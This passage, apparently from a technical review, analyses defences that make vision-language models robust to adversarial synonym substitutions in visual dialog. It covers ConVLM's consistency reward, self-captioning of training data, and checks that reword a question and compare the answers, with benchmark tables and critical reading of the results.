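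GPT-4.1 wrote such pairs, with answers, for 5,000 photographs from COCO. The model then answered each question eight times, and each answer earned a reward:

$$r = r_{acc} + 0.5\, r_{con}$$

The first term is 1 if the answer is right. The second is meant to be 1 if the two answers are logically compatible. In the implementation, it is 1 if both answers are right or both are wrong, which a program decides by matching strings:

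| This answer | Answer to the paired question | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 1.5 |
| right | wrong | 1.0 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.5 |
| wrong | right | 0 |

Training makes answers with above-average rewards more probable. The test set, ConVBench, has 686 images, each with one pair of questions that human annotators checked. These results are percentages for the 3-billion-parameter version. V*Bench is a separate benchmark for visual search.

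| Version | Both right or both wrong | Both right | V*Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, before training | 41.9 | 33.2 | 64.4 |
| ConVLM-3B | 69.3 | 64.4 | 80.2 |
| No accuracy reward | 67.1 | 61.7 | 75.5 |
| Consistency weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5 | 67.4 | 60.3 | 76.3 |
| Different training questions | 49.9 | 41.7 | 75.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, same data | 72.6 | 67.0 | 57.7 |

ConVLM improved a great deal, but the consistency reward may not be the main reason. The paper labels the fourth row as the version without the consistency reward, but that version still uses the reward at a lower weight. No version used the accuracy reward alone, so it is unclear what the consistency reward adds. Changing the training questions made a much larger difference.

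The third row is surprising, because the consistency reward is the same for two wrong answers as for two right ones. A likely explanation is that the reward strengthens whatever the model already does most often. If the model gets the paired question right in six of eight attempts, a right answer earns the reward three times as often as a wrong one. If it gets the paired question right only twice, a wrong answer earns the reward more often.

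Some of the gain may also come from learning the expected answer format. Most of the questions have two possible answers, so guessing would give consistent answers for about half of the pairs, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B was consistent on only 41.9%. LLaVA-1.6-7B answered both questions correctly in 3.7% of pairs, while guessing would give about 25%. String matching may be rejecting correct answers that are worded differently.

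ConVLM's questions also differ from each other much more than "stores" and "retailers" do, and its tests include no synonym attack and no dialog. One could apply the same reward to pairs that differ in a single word, but would have to check that the pairs are equivalent. Rewarding the same answer for "fireplace" and "furnace" would teach the model to ignore a real difference, just as a shared code does. *RoParQ* (2025) uses questions closer to synonym substitution. It trains text-only language models on paraphrases and reports that small models can become as consistent as much larger ones.

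### Captions as a second source

Yu and Rieser suggest that repeated information in the dialog history protects a model. If so, giving models more text that repeats what the image shows might make them more robust.

Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*, tested a version of this idea. They divide the information that an image and a text provide about an answer into four parts:

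$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

$R$ is the information that both inputs contain, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the information found only in the first and only in the second, and $S$ is the information available only when the two are combined. Training data for vision-language models tends to concentrate information in the image, so models learn to use the image. Adding a caption to the text copies some of that information into the text, which raises $R$.

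For classification tasks, a program estimates these quantities and selects the examples where the image alone contributes most. It leaves out examples that depend on the combination of image and text, because a caption can disrupt what the model should learn from them. The estimates don't work for free-form answers, so for general training Ryan and colleagues simply added captions to 25% or 50% of about 984,000 examples.

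On HallusionBench, which tests models with misleading images and questions, the 50% version reduced image-misreading errors by an average of 38.3% across three small SmolVLM models. Errors attributed to the text rose by 15.2% and those attributed to both inputs by 42.9%, but overall accuracy rose by 4.0 percentage points.

The closest test to a word attack adds, deletes or replaces random characters in questions about images. The table gives the relative change in performance at the mildest of five levels:

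| Model | No captions added | Captions on 25% | Captions on 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM 256M | −28.6% | −25.5% | −26.2% |
| SmolVLM 500M | −19.7% | −19.3% | −22.6% |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | −15.1% | −16.9% | −18.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 4B | −25.0% | −34.8% | −24.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | −23.2% | −25.3% | −21.9% |

Robustness did not improve consistently, and most of the differences were smaller than the standard deviations, which ranged from about 3 to 7 points. Only the smallest model was more robust with both amounts of captions. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that a model that uses the text more is also harmed more when the text is damaged, which is a disadvantage when the attack changes the question.

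These results don't contradict Yu and Rieser's explanation, because the setting is different. MCA-I-H already has a caption when it receives the altered question. Ryan and colleagues describe adding captions to the training data, not to the test questions, so their models had learned from repeated information but had no second source to use at test time. Misspellings are also a different problem from synonyms. A better test would have the model describe the image, add the description to the conversation, and then ask about the "residence". Neither this approach nor the original method has a published result for synonym attacks on dialog questions.

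### Asking in several wordings

A developer who can't retrain the model can still ask it the same question several times in different words. If the answers disagree, the system can flag the question, take the majority answer or ask the user what they meant.

Say that a share $p$ of the possible wordings leads to one particular wrong answer, and that the attacker has found one of them. With $m$ independent random rewordings, at least one will give a different answer with probability

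$$1 - p^m$$

One defence is to reword the input several times and check whether the model's answer changes. Let $p$ be the probability that a rewording misleads the model in the same way as the original. At least one of three independent rewordings will then expose the problem 99% of the time if $p = 0.2$, but only 27% of the time if $p = 0.9$. The check therefore works best against rare harmful wordings, which an attacker's search is good at finding.

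The rewordings are not really independent. A program that starts from "Are any of them retailers?" might produce "Do any of them look like retailers?" and "Can you see any retailers?" All three keep the harmful word, and the model may answer "no" each time. The program should have instructions to replace the content words, not just rearrange the sentence. Even then, it can't undo a change of meaning, because nothing in "Is the furnace lit?" shows that the user typed "fireplace".

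With three rewordings, the model answers four questions per round instead of one, or 40 instead of 10 over ten rounds. Each answer requires the image and the conversation so far, and another model has to write the rewordings. This takes about four times as much computation, though the delay may be short because the queries can run at the same time.

Flagging questions whose answers change under rewording also produces false alarms. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that text-only models gave at least two different answers to 15% to 30% of questions when the wording varied. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, even the most stable of four systems for tissue images changed a quarter of its answers when only the sentence framing the question varied. Rosenfeld and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B suggest that flagging every question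 with an unstable answer would catch about half of the model's errors, but that about two thirds of the flagged answers would be correct.

Taking a vote among the answers to different wordings of a question may make better use of the extra answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 text-only models and found that they often answered at least one version of a question correctly but failed on others. Having a model write its own paraphrases recovered some of the missed correct answers. A vote can't help when most wordings lead to the same mistake.

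*Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (2025) adjusts the model's parameters while it is in use, so that its answers to rephrased questions agree. This requires access to the parameters, so the paper tests only open models. Like the simpler checks, the method has no published test against synonym attacks in a visual dialog.
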